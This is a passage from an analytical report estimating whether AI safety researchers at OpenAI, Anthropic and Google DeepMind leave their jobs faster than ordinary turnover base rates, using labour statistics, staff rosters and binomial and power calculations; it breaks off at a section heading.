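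The starting date is the hardest problem to fix. The roster exists only because of OpenAI's crisis, so the year it covers began with an event that gave some safety staff a reason to leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune that his concerns predated the crisis, but that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety had "sort of sealed the deal". A roster from a quieter month might have shown a much smaller gap between safety teams and everyone else.

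## Ordinary turnover in technology companies and research laboratories

About a tenth of the people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, outside its two long-term safety teams, had left a year later. Published turnover figures for roughly similar workers at other employers range from under 10% a year to more than 50%, mostly because they measure different things. Whether a safety team that lost a quarter of its members in a year had high or low turnover therefore depends on which figure is used for comparison.

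### Quits and layoffs in the official figures

In its monthly JOLTS survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks US employers how many people they hired and lost. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives average monthly rates for 2025. Multiplying the exit rates by 12 gives annual exits per person employed.

In the information sector, an average of 1.3% of staff quit each month and 2.8% left for any reason, or 15.6% and 33.6% a year. In professional and business services, 27.6% quit and 55.2% left for any reason each year. The Bureau rounds monthly rates to one decimal place, so a published rate of 1.3% corresponds to an annual rate between about 15.0% and 16.2%.

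An AI lab could plausibly belong to either the information sector or professional and business services, but neither is a close match. The information sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. Professional and business services combines technical firms with administrative support and waste collection. The release has no separate figures for software companies or commercial research.

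Layoffs make the choice of figure even more important. In 2021, 610,000 people quit jobs in the information sector and employers laid off or discharged 360,000. By 2025, quits had fallen to 437,000 and layoffs and discharges had risen to 447,000. The gap then widened. From April to July 2026, quits in the sector averaged about 1.0% a month, or 12% a year, while layoffs and discharges averaged 1.75%, or 21% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In October the monthly layoff rate reached 2.7%, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026).

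The frontier labs were mostly hiring fast over these years, and few of the reported safety departures were layoffs. Using the sector's 34% as a base rate would therefore compare the labs with companies that were cutting jobs. The quit rate is a better starting point for a growing lab, with a small allowance for dismissals if the count of departing safety staff includes them.

The base rate should also come from the same period as the departures. The annual quit rate in the information sector fell from about 22% in 2021 to 18% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of safety departures at OpenAI covers 2024, so it should be compared with the 18% rate. Using the 12% rate from the spring and summer of 2026 would make the same departures look 50% higher relative to the base rate.

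Single months are too erratic to use for estimating annual turnover. The quit rate in the information sector was 0.9% in April 2026 and 1.2% in May, which would be 11% and 14% a year. The total separations rate swings more. It was 2.3% in September 2025 and 3.4% in September 2026, or 28% and 41% annualised, according to the September 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

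Larger workplaces lose a smaller share of their staff. Between April and July 2026, private workplaces with 5,000 or more employees had annual rates of about 11% for quits and about 20% for all exits. For workplaces with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, the rates were 21% and roughly 40%. OpenAI and Anthropic are both close to the 5,000-employee boundary. But the survey sorts individual workplaces rather than whole companies, and these figures combine all private industries, so they show only that turnover varies with workplace size.

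The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, seems to have no official turnover series as detailed as the US one. Analysts can apply the US rates to DeepMind, but British contracts and notice periods differ, and some DeepMind researchers have had non-compete terms that would delay a move.

### How many of the original staff leave

Total separations across the US economy came to 3.3% a month in 2025, or about 40% a year. The annual figure is higher than the share of people employed at the start of the year who had left their employer by the end, because it also counts people who were hired and left within the year. Someone who takes a job in March and leaves in July adds one separation but would not appear on a staff list from either January.

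The Bureau's separate household survey gives a better idea of how many of the original staff leave. In January 2026, 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026). If total employment had stayed constant, these newcomers would have replaced an equal number of people who had left since the previous January, or about 21% of the original workforce. That is roughly half the rate in the employer survey.

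The 21% estimate is rough. It would be too high if employment grew, because some newcomers would have filled new posts rather than replaced people who left. The two surveys also cover slightly different people, since the household survey asks only about each person's main job. But differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this large. It probably arises because a fairly small number of short-lived jobs produce a large share of all exits.

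Counts of safety departures usually start from a roster, so they need a base rate of the second kind. For the information sector, two assumptions give a rough range:

- If every employee had the same 2.8% chance of leaving each month, 29% of a roster would be gone after a year.
- If short-lived jobs were as common as in the economy as a whole, the figure would be about 17%.

The same two calculations give a range of 8% to 15% of a roster for quits alone. OpenAI's 10%, which includes every kind of exit, looks fairly ordinary compared with this range and low compared with the range for all exits.

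The household survey also measures median tenure, which was 4.1 years in January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*). EconoTimes reports that this was up from 3.9 years in 2024, the first increase between surveys since 2012. Tenure can't replace an exit rate at a growing AI lab, but the breakdown by age and education is useful for choosing a comparison group.

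According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024), median tenure was 2.7 years for workers aged 25 to 34 and 4.6 years for those aged 35 to 44. In the younger group, 28% had been with their employer for 12 months or less, compared with 17.5% in the older group. If a lab's safety researchers are mostly in their late twenties and its managers mostly in their forties, one would expect the researchers to leave more often, regardless of their views on safety.

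Workers aged 25 to 34 with a doctoral or professional degree had a median tenure of 1.9 years, nearly a year less than people of the same age with just a bachelor's degree. Much of the difference may come from graduating later rather than changing jobs more often, since a 30-year-old who finished a doctorate at 28 can have spent at most about two years in a job that began afterwards. The 28% for all workers in their late twenties and early thirties has a similar weakness, because some of them were new to work and had not left any employer.

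### Company figures and the effect of shares

Technology companies that publish attrition in their annual or sustainability reports often give only the voluntary figure, which can be much lower than the total. Quits made up 45% of exits in the information sector in 2025, so a company with the same mix and voluntary attrition of 10% would lose about 22% of its staff a year.

Some exits are also hard to classify. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that Mira Murati, the company's chief executive, told staff she had dismissed him. An OpenAI executive wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. A voluntary attrition rate would omit his exit if it was a dismissal, but the executive's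 account makes it look more like a resignation that the employer brought forward.

A turnover rate for "the tech industry" should not serve as a base rate unless it comes with a year, a population and a definition, even if it is widely repeated. Without those details, readers can't tell whether it includes layoffs or whether it covers only programmers or all employees.

Pay in shares affects when people leave. Many technology companies grant shares that vest, which means employees come to own them in instalments over several years, often with nothing in the first year. Someone who is unhappy after nine months has a good reason to stay three more. Exits become rarer before each vesting date and more common after it.

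Departures that cluster after shares first vest can look like an exodus in a team that a company hired all at once. Suppose a lab hires 40 people in the same month, one leaves during the first year, and five more leave in the next three months, after their first shares vest. Annualising those three months gives an attrition rate of 42%, while the annualised rate over the full 15 months is 12%. Safety teams that labs hired quickly could easily show this pattern.

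Employers can change when staff tend to leave by changing how their shares vest. Kahn and Goldman wrote that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large share packages with faster vesting, which let them turn shares into cash, sometimes within months. Faster vesting makes the job more attractive but removes a reason to stay for four years.

An expected stock-market listing has a similar effect on a larger scale. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic who expect their shares to become easy to sell have a reason to stay until then, and staff elsewhere have a reason to join. Low attrition before a listing may partly reflect this wait. If so, departures could rise across the company, including among safety staff, once employees can sell.

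Fast growth can raise or lower attrition. In the economy as a whole, recent hires seem to leave much more often than established staff, since about half of the year's separations must have been people hired during that year. A typical employer that hires heavily should therefore expect its turnover rate to rise. At a lab where new staff are waiting for their first shares, heavy hiring could lower the rate instead. A base rate from companies of stable size may therefore be too high or too low for a lab that doubles in size every year, and it is hard to know in advance which.

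### Universities, government and research laboratories

Researchers at universities and public research institutes, where safety researchers might otherwise work, generally leave less often. The official statistics do not separate out US national laboratories, corporate research labs or government AI institutes. The closest categories are education and government, where most employees are not researchers.

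Workers in state and local education, which includes public schools and universities, quit at a rate of 0.8% a month in 2025, or about 10% a year. The rate in private educational services was 1.4% a month, or 17% a year, slightly above the information sector's. The lower rate in state and local education therefore appears to be due more to public employment than to education.

Public employees had a median tenure of 6.2 years in January 2024, compared with 3.5 years in the private sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025) gives medians of 6.5 years for federal staff, 6.4 for local government and 5.7 for state government. The Bureau gives age as one reason for the longer tenure, since about three-quarters of government workers were at least 35, compared with three-fifths of private ones. Job security, pensions that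 reward long service and permanent academic posts probably also keep people in place, and fewer rival employers can double a civil servant's pay.

Federal turnover rose in 2025. Quits went from about 6% in 2024 to 10%, and total separations from 13% to 22%. In September 2025 alone, 4.7% of federal employees left. Anyone measuring attrition at a US government AI institute that year would have to check whether staff left for reasons particular to the institute or as part of the wider rise in federal departures. For most purposes, 2024 is the safer year to use for a federal base rate.

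Fixed-term posts are one of the largest sources of distortion in research turnover figures. If an institute has 60 permanent researchers and 40 on two-year contracts, 20 contracts might end in a year. If four permanent researchers also resign and nobody on a contract leaves early, total attrition is 24%, but attrition among permanent researchers is less than 7%. Dividing the four resignations by all 100 staff gives 4%, which is too low because the denominator includes contract staff whose scheduled departures are not counted.

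The same institute could therefore report a turnover rate of 4%, 7% or 24%. Frontier labs employ most of their safety staff on open-ended contracts, so 7% is the figure to compare with theirs. Outsiders can rarely calculate this figure from published totals, which usually don't separate staff on open-ended contracts from the rest.

Corporate research labs would be a closer match than universities or government, but there is little public evidence on their turnover. The best available figure may be the turnover rate of roughly 11% a year implied by Nolan's report on the researchers credited on DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper. They had just produced a famous result, so rivals had more reason to approach them than to approach most researchers.

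### The base rates side by side

The table converts the figures to annual rates. Only the "Quits only" column is restricted to voluntary exits. The official rates divide exits by average employment, except in the second row, which is estimated from the tenure survey. The OpenAI and AlphaFold2 figures come from tracking a named or fixed group of people.

| Group | Period | All exits | Quits only | Source |
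|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employees | 2025 | 40% | 24% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| All US employees, share of original staff | Year to January 2026 | About 21% | Not available | Calculated from EconoTimes |
| US information sector | 2025 | 34% | 16% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US professional and business services | 2025 | 55% | 28% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US private workplaces with 5,000 or more staff | April–July 2026 | 20% | 11% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
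| US private educational services | 2025 | 26% | 17% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US state and local education | 2025 | 17% | 10% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US federal government | 2024 | 13% | 6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US federal government | 2025 | 22% | 10% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Engineers at 12 large technology companies | Not stated | About 9%, type of exit not stated | Not available | SignalFire |
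| OpenAI staff outside two safety teams | November 2023–November 2024 | About 10% | Not available | orthonormal |
| AlphaFold2 authors at DeepMind | July 2021–August 2026 | About 11% | Not available | Nolan |

The three figures from technology companies and labs all fall between 9% and 11%, although they come from different methods and years. They are well below the total exit rates for the sectors such companies might belong to. This suggests that 10% is a reasonable first guess for established technical staff and that 30% would be far too high. But none of the three covers a large sample of AI researchers during the competition for hires in 2025 and 2026.

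### The AI talent market of 2025 and 2026

The national figures show that people in information jobs were quitting less often, but leading AI researchers were in a very different job market. Kahn and Goldman wrote that Meta had reportedly offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in late 2025. Meta also hired Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence, the start-up he had founded with Ilya Sutskever.

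Meta recruited from OpenAI as well. The automated lists from August 2026 show at most 14 researchers who had gone from OpenAI to Meta since the start of 2025. At a company with thousands of employees, 14 departures in about 20 months would add well under one percentage point to annual attrition. If all 14 came from a group of 100 leading researchers, they would add nearly nine points to that group's rate. Competition for talent could therefore have almost doubled ordinary attrition among the most sought-after researchers without visibly changing a company-wide rate.

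Some safety researchers can run large training experiments, so they may get offers from the same recruiters as colleagues who work on model capabilities. Policy researchers probably get fewer offers. Comparing a team of these safety researchers with all OpenAI staff, including recruiters and accountants, would make the team's attrition look more unusual than it was.

Thinking Machines shows how quickly a group with no particular safety role can lose its senior people. In one week of January 2026, Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and reports named two more researchers who were leaving. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* later described Lilian Weng as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused position. A few days later, The Information reported she was rejoining OpenAI.

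A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This is one anonymous person's account, though the person was in contact with staff there. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the lack of a clear product direction. Kahn and Goldman added that young labs may struggle to get enough computing power and their shares may seem riskier than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

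The likely causes of these departures were pay, computing power and business plans, though many people would have looked for a safety explanation if five safety researchers had left one lab in a week. Axios noted in June 2026 that one major departure can lead to others, just as one important hire can attract more. Ordinary research teams can therefore be expected to have clusters of exits, and three departures close together may be a single event in which the first led to the others.

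The best-known departures from DeepMind came that month. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design most language models use, left for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, so even very large payments do not guarantee that someone will stay.

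Two departures barely change the attrition rate of an organisation as large as DeepMind. More DeepMind researchers may well have been leaving in 2026 than in earlier years, but the public figures, including Zeki's, don't establish how many more.

When a lab hires many people from one company, that company can also appear to have high attrition. Axios reported that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That would be almost a tenth of OpenAI's staff, but it is less than half of one percent of Apple's workforce of well over 100,000. The number also includes anyone who left Apple years ago and worked elsewhere before joining OpenAI.

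Some of the pressure on researchers to move may be temporary. Axios wrote that some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, while others worry that AI systems will take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining position. Both are reasons to move soon. Several of Meta's expensive recruits left shortly after they arrived, some of them for OpenAI. A researcher who moves twice in a year adds an exit at two companies. A base rate from 2023 would miss much of this movement, and one from the summer of 2025 might be too high for a quieter year.

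People who do not work on safety may also leave partly because of it. According to Axios, top researchers consider whether a company's leaders use power responsibly, along with pay, computing power and the company's prospects. Exits like Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic raise the comparison group's attrition rate, so a safety team could lose people over safety and still have about the same rate as other researchers.

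## Testing whether safety staff leave faster than others

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16. To compare that drop with the base rate, we need to know how long it took. Goldman wrote that the staff had left "in the past several months", and Kokotajlo described an exodus in 2024. Goldman's article came out on August 26, so eight months is a reasonable assumption.

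SignalFire's retention study implies attrition of about 18% a year at OpenAI. At that rate, a group of 30 people would lose just under 12.5% of its members in eight months, or about 3.7 people, whereas Kokotajlo's figures imply 14 exits.

A group of 30 is small enough for luck to matter. Fourteen of the 30 left within eight months, which is 47%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 64%. Roughly speaking, any underlying exit rate in that range could easily have produced 14 exits. (The interval uses Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups than the usual textbook one.) The equivalent annual rate is 61%, with an interval from 42% to 78%, so even the low end is more than twice the base rate.

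The binomial distribution gives the probability of a result this extreme if nothing unusual was happening. If each of the 30 people had the same 12.5% chance of leaving, and each decided independently of the others, the probability of 14 or more exits would be

P(14 or more) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.125^*k* × 0.875^(30 − *k*), summed from *k* = 14 to 30

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. The answer is about 5 in a million.

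Changing the uncertain inputs makes the result less extreme, but it remains unlikely. If the 14 people left over twelve months instead of eight, the expected number of exits rises to 5.4 and the probability of seeing so many rises to about 3 in 10,000. If headcount fell from 28 to 17, rather than from about 30 to about 16, then 11 people left, and the probability over eight months is also about 3 in 10,000. With both changes, it is 7 in 1,000. The base rate would have to be around 40% a year for chance to plausibly explain 14 exits from 30 people in eight months.

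### Why five in a million overstates the case

The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, that nobody chose the team or the period because of the exits, and that the roster is correct. All three are doubtful, and the first matters most.

Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, but people who never discuss leaving can still react to the same event. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team, so everyone on it had a new reason to reconsider their job at the same time.

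The dates fit this explanation. El Observador gives departure dates for nine people who left OpenAI in 2024 and had either worked on safety or criticised the company over it. Five of them (Ilya Sutskever, Gretchen Krueger, Jan Leike, Carroll Wainwright and Todor Markov) left in the 23 days from May 14 to June 5. If the nine departures had been spread evenly over the year, a period of that length would contain fewer than one on average. People who criticise an employer in public may be more likely to follow one another out than people who leave quietly, so departures among safety staff in general are probably less clustered than these nine.

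Researchers outside safety also leave in groups, as they did at Thinking Machines Lab. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company, according to Nolan. Two AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed John Jumper to Anthropic that summer. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that people who set up their own companies were "bringing some of their friends with them".

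Dismissals can be even more closely linked. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in simultaneous meetings after a single investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A binomial test would count these firings as three independent events, although the company investigated all three people over the same suspected leak.

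A simple model of clustered exits divides the 30 people into groups whose members either all leave or all stay, and gives each group the same 12.5% chance of leaving. The expected number of exits is still 3.7, but large numbers of exits become much more likely.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance of 14 or more exits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone decides alone) | 30 | 5 in a million |
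| 2 | 15 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 220 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 in 34 |

In practice, some people stay when their closest collaborators leave, so the last row is close to a worst case. But modest clustering is enough to turn a result that should almost never happen into one that would happen now and then.

The choice of period makes this worse. Kokotajlo and Goldman were discussing OpenAI's safety staff in the summer of 2024 because people had noticed that they were leaving. Nobody published a similar estimate for a team that few people had left. If the leading labs had ten teams of this size, and each had a 1 in 34 chance of losing 14 people, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 26%.

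Fourteen exits look plausible without any unusual cause only when both clustering and selection are taken into account. Selection alone is not enough, because if everyone decided independently whether to leave, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of seeing such a case even among 1,000 teams.

Looking only at exits after the estimate appeared partly solves this problem, because those exits can't have influenced the choice of period. At least three more people who worked on safety or alignment left OpenAI before the end of 2024: Miles Brundage in October, and Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell in November. If all three were among Kokotajlo's 16, that is three exits in four months, compared with about one expected. The probability of three or more is about 8%, assuming independence. This is weak evidence in the same direction as the original estimate, and it isn't clear that Kokotajlo counted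 any of the three.

The exit rate would still be well above the base rate if Kokotajlo had forgotten ten people who were still at the company. The true figure would then be 14 exits from 40 people, or 35%. At the base rate, one would expect only five exits, and the probability of 14 or more would be about 2 in 10,000. For 14 exits to match the base rate, the roster would need 112 people, so he would have had to forget more than 80 colleagues.

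OpenAI's AGI safety staff therefore probably left at a higher rate than is usual for the company. How much higher is unclear, and the figure of 5 in a million is not a reliable estimate of the odds that this was a coincidence.

### What the letter roster adds

The roster and closing date for the count based on the November 2023 staff letter were set before most of the exits, which avoids some of these problems. The September 2024 figures cover only ten months, so the table shows them as annual rates.

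| Group | Exits in ten months | Annual attrition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signers, counted by hand | 37 of 702 (5.3%) | 6.3% |
| Signers, counted from profile data | 41 of 702 (5.8%) | 7.0% |
| Staff not on the leaked letter | 19 of 68 (27.9%) | 32.5% |

The groups' departure rates differ by far more than chance would normally explain. The 95% interval for the annualised rate is about 22% to 45% for unlisted staff and about 5% to 9% for signers in the profile data, which Sherwood News commissioned. These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the headcount used to calculate the number of unlisted staff.

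The 68 unlisted people are only a rough stand-in for safety staff, since eight of the 19 known to have left had no close connection with the Superalignment team. The later comparison by team is more useful. One-year retention was about 50% on the two long-term safety teams and 90% elsewhere. Chance could explain that gap if the two teams were small enough, but the count does not include their sizes.

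| Combined size of the two teams | Exits expected at 10% | Exits if half left | Probability if people decide alone | Probability if they leave in fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 19% |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 7 in a million | 5% |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.5% |

The safety staff most likely numbered about 40. At that size, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between their departure rate and that of other staff, even if people left in groups of five, so the gap is probably real.

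This does not show that safety staff are always more likely to leave, because both teams were closed during the year. A closed team may lose half its members whatever it works on. Separating the effect of closure from that of safety work would require knowing how many people leave when a lab closes a research team unrelated to safety, and there seems to be no public figure for that.

### Why OpenAI's rate looks like both 7% and 18%

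The letter count puts attrition among OpenAI's signers at about 7% a year, while SignalFire's study implies about 18% for the same company at roughly the same time. A safety team's attrition would look about two and a half times as high relative to the 7% baseline as to the 18% one, so an analyst could pick whichever figure suited the argument.

Part of the gap exists because the 7% excludes staff who were not on the letter, and they left far more often. Adding the 19 known leavers among them raises the company-wide rate to about 9%.

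The September count also missed some exits. By November, about 10% of staff outside the two safety teams had left. If those teams had 40 members and lost half of them, the whole company lost about 12% of its November 2023 staff in a year.

| Measure | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Letter signers, from profile data | 7% |
| The same, plus known leavers who were not on the letter | 9% |
| All staff after a full year, if the two safety teams had 40 members | 12% |
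| New hires in their first two years, from SignalFire | 18% |

The last two rows still differ by about six points, but they cover different cohorts. SignalFire followed people from the day they were hired, so someone who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in the summer of 2023 lowers the two-year retention rate. That person does not appear on a roster from November 2023, which includes only people who still worked there. Some of them had been at the company for years and may have been unlikely to leave.

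Many of the 770 employees were also very new. OpenAI's headcount had been 375 that February, so more than half had joined since then. Some of them may have stayed until their first shares vested, but most passed their first anniversary during the ten-month count, so waiting to vest can't be the whole explanation.

The periods differ as well, since some of the exits that SignalFire recorded probably happened before the letter existed.

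Interns and contractors may account for some of the rest. The hand count tried to exclude contractors, but SignalFire does not mention removing people on short contracts. If a tenth of OpenAI's apparent hires were on short contracts and all of them left within two years, retention among the others would be 74% instead of 67%. Their annual attrition would be about 14%, close to the 12% from the roster.

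These explanations are plausible, but the published data do not show how much each contributes. The 18% base rate is the safer choice for testing Kokotajlo's claim because it makes it harder to conclude that people were leaving unusually fast. At that rate, one would expect 3.7 exits from 30 people in eight months, compared with 1.4 at a base rate of 7%.

### Choosing a comparison group

A base rate for turnover is more useful the more closely the people it covers resemble safety staff. The possible comparison groups, from worst to best, are all technology workers, everyone at the same lab, and the lab's other researchers with similar tenure and seniority. CNN (2026) acknowledged that Silicon Valley is "known for high turnover" when it reported the February 2026 departures, but that description doesn't provide a rate to compare with the number of people who left.

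Comparing safety staff with technology workers in general accounts for changes in the job market, such as a slump or boom in hiring, but not for conditions at a particular lab, such as its pay, a rising share price or a fight over who runs it. The comparison group also covers very different jobs. SignalFire's turnover rates for engineers and sales staff differ by about four percentage points, so the mix of occupations alone can shift the base rate.

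Comparing safety staff with everyone else at the same lab is much better, because events such as an approaching stock market listing or the board firing the chief executive affect both groups. The main weakness is that the comparison group includes recruiters, accountants and salespeople, who get different offers from other companies.

The best comparison group is non-safety researchers at the same lab who joined at about the same time and have similar seniority. Both groups hold shares on similar terms and hear from many of the same recruiters, so if safety researchers still leave more often, the likely reasons are their work or how the lab treats it.

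Even within one lab, safety staff can leave at a higher rate than other researchers because more of them are new. For example, a lab might lose 20% of staff with less than two years' service each year and 8% of longer-serving staff, whatever they work on. If 80% of the safety team had less than two years' service, the team would lose 17.6% of its members a year. If only 40% of other researchers were that new, their group would lose 12.8%. The gap of 4.8 percentage points would disappear if the analyst compared safety staff with other researchers within each tenure group.

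No lab or data firm seems to have published a rate for a matched group like this. Someone with access to profile data could approximate one for OpenAI by starting with the 702 names on the letter, keeping only the researchers, and matching each safety researcher with two or three non-safety researchers who joined within six months of them. This sample would still leave out many safety researchers, because their names aren't on the letter.

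Until then, it makes sense to try several imperfect comparison groups and see whether the answer changes. The next table shows how many of 30 people would be expected to leave in eight months at each group's turnover rate.

| Comparison group | Annual rate | Expected exits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at 12 large technology companies | 9% | 1.8 |
| US information sector, share of a roster, 2025 | 17–29% | 3.5–6.1 |
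| OpenAI staff outside the two safety teams | 10% | 2.0 |
| OpenAI research and engineering staff, 2025 | About 14% | About 3 |
| OpenAI new hires in their first two years | 18% | 3.7 |
| OpenAI authors of four papers from 2019 and 2020 | About 30% | 6.3 |

At any of these groups' rates, we would expect fewer than half of the 14 exits, so the conclusion that OpenAI lost safety staff unusually fast holds whichever group is used for comparison. The size of the excess depends on the group. Fourteen exits is nearly eight times the number expected at the engineers' rate, but only a little over twice the number expected at the early authors' rate.

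The authors' rate may also be too high to serve as a base rate. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and one of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had left because they felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority, according to El Observador. If some of the 24 authors no longer at OpenAI were part of that group, the rate meant to measure ordinary turnover includes people who left over safety.

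Safety staff at one lab could also be compared with safety staff at another. This controls for the type of work instead of the employer, so it would show whether OpenAI was losing safety researchers faster than its rivals. It would not show whether safety researchers leave more often than colleagues in other roles, since every lab might be losing safety researchers at a high rate.

### Names without a roster

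For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of these calculations is possible, because there are names of leavers but no roster.

News reports named four people leaving DeepMind between July and October 2026, though some of them may not count as safety staff. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reported that Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind for more than two years, announced his resignation in July. By October, Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* had listed Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels among the researchers and safety workers leaving the big labs.

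Four departures in four months could be routine turnover or a warning sign, depending on how many safety staff the lab has. SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind implies that about 4% of staff leave in that time. If DeepMind has 100 safety staff, the expected number of exits is four. If it has 30, the expected number is about 1.2, and the probability of four or more is only 3%. More reporting on the four people who left would not show which case applies.

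A hypothetical team of 200, the number of safety staff Zico Kolter gave for OpenAI, illustrates the problem at Anthropic. At Anthropic's implied annual attrition rate of 10.6%, a team that size would lose about 21 people a year for ordinary reasons, and any number from 13 to 30 would be within the normal range of chance.

News reports from 2026 name only three people who left Anthropic's safety staff: Mrinank Sharma, Dylan Scandinaro and, in Punto Informatico, Joe Benton. That is well below the 21 departures expected from a team of 200, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually good at keeping its safety staff. The team may be much smaller than 200, or reporters may have missed most of the people who left.

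This also limits what we can conclude from a new wave of resignations. If five more safety researchers left Anthropic next month and all of them wrote about it, the press's list of departures would more than double. Total exits for the year could still be below average, because most of the 21 expected exits are people who leave quietly.

### How many people it would take

Even with a perfect roster, a small safety team may have too few exits to show whether its attrition rate is unusual. The amount of data can be measured in person-years, where one person-year is one employee observed for one year. A team of 30 followed for two years provides about 60 person-years if the lab replaces everyone who leaves.

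Take a base rate of 15% a year and a safety team whose true rate is twice that. The number of person-years needed to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)²

which comes to about 53. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. (Statisticians call that chance the power of the test.) The formula treats the base rate as known exactly. If the analyst has to measure it in a comparison group of the same size, each group needs about 121 person-years.

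| Base rate | Safety staff's true rate | Person-years if the base rate is known | Person-years in each group if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 7 | 20 |
| 15% | 30% | 53 | 121 |
| 10% | 20% | 86 | 199 |
| 15% | 20% | 430 | 905 |

The top row is approximate because the formula is unreliable for very small numbers. It still shows why OpenAI's two safety teams stand out even though nobody knows exactly how many people were on them. A gap between 10% and 50% is wide enough to detect with a few dozen people.

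A team of 30 would need about 21 months to supply 53 person-years of data. OpenAI disbanded three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, also a span of 21 months, so a single team may not last long enough to be measured. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. The same team would need more than 14 years to detect a rise in annual turnover from 15% to 20%.

Clustering raises these requirements further. Statisticians allow for it by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each working group and *ρ* measures how strongly their decisions to stay or leave are correlated, from 0 if they decide independently to 1 if they always do the same thing. With groups of five and a *ρ* of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, which raises the 53 person-years to about 95. The actual value of *ρ* for AI labs is unknown.

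A study could pool several teams or labs to reach the required size, as long as it used the same definition of safety staff everywhere and compared each team with colleagues at its own lab. Pooling would show whether safety staff in general leave more often, but not which lab was responsible, and one lab with a very high rate could make the others look worse than they are.

A broad roster at one large lab would also be big enough. If OpenAI published the names of the 200 people in Kolter's count, one year of observation would be enough to detect a doubling in the departure rate from 10% to 20%, even with the multiplier of 1.8.

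The petition *Pacing the Frontier* may be the closest thing to a new public roster. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) puts the number of OpenAI employees who signed it at 394. If they left at the 14% a year estimated for OpenAI's researchers and engineers, about 55 would leave within a year, and a study of all 394 could reliably distinguish a true rate of 19% or more from that estimate. But the signers are self-selected, and most of them may not work on safety. To learn about safety staff, someone would have to identify them among the 394 now, before seeing who leaves. If there were 60, a year would be just long enough to distinguish a 30% departure rate from a 15% one, provided that they decided independently whether to leave.

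## Telling safety-motivated exits from routine ones

A large enough study could show that safety staff leave faster than their colleagues, but not why. To find out why, an analyst has to separate safety-motivated exits from routine ones. An exit is safety-motivated if disagreement or worry about safety contributed materially to it. Routine exits have ordinary causes such as pay, career plans, family, fatigue or a reorganisation.

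The definition says "materially" because most people have several reasons for leaving a job. In the summer of 2026, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind might have objected to Google's new deal with the Pentagon, had a better offer from a rival and been exhausted. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) listed burnout among the lab's troubles that August. The researcher might not know which of these reasons mattered most, and an outsider would be even less likely to know.

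### What people say when they leave

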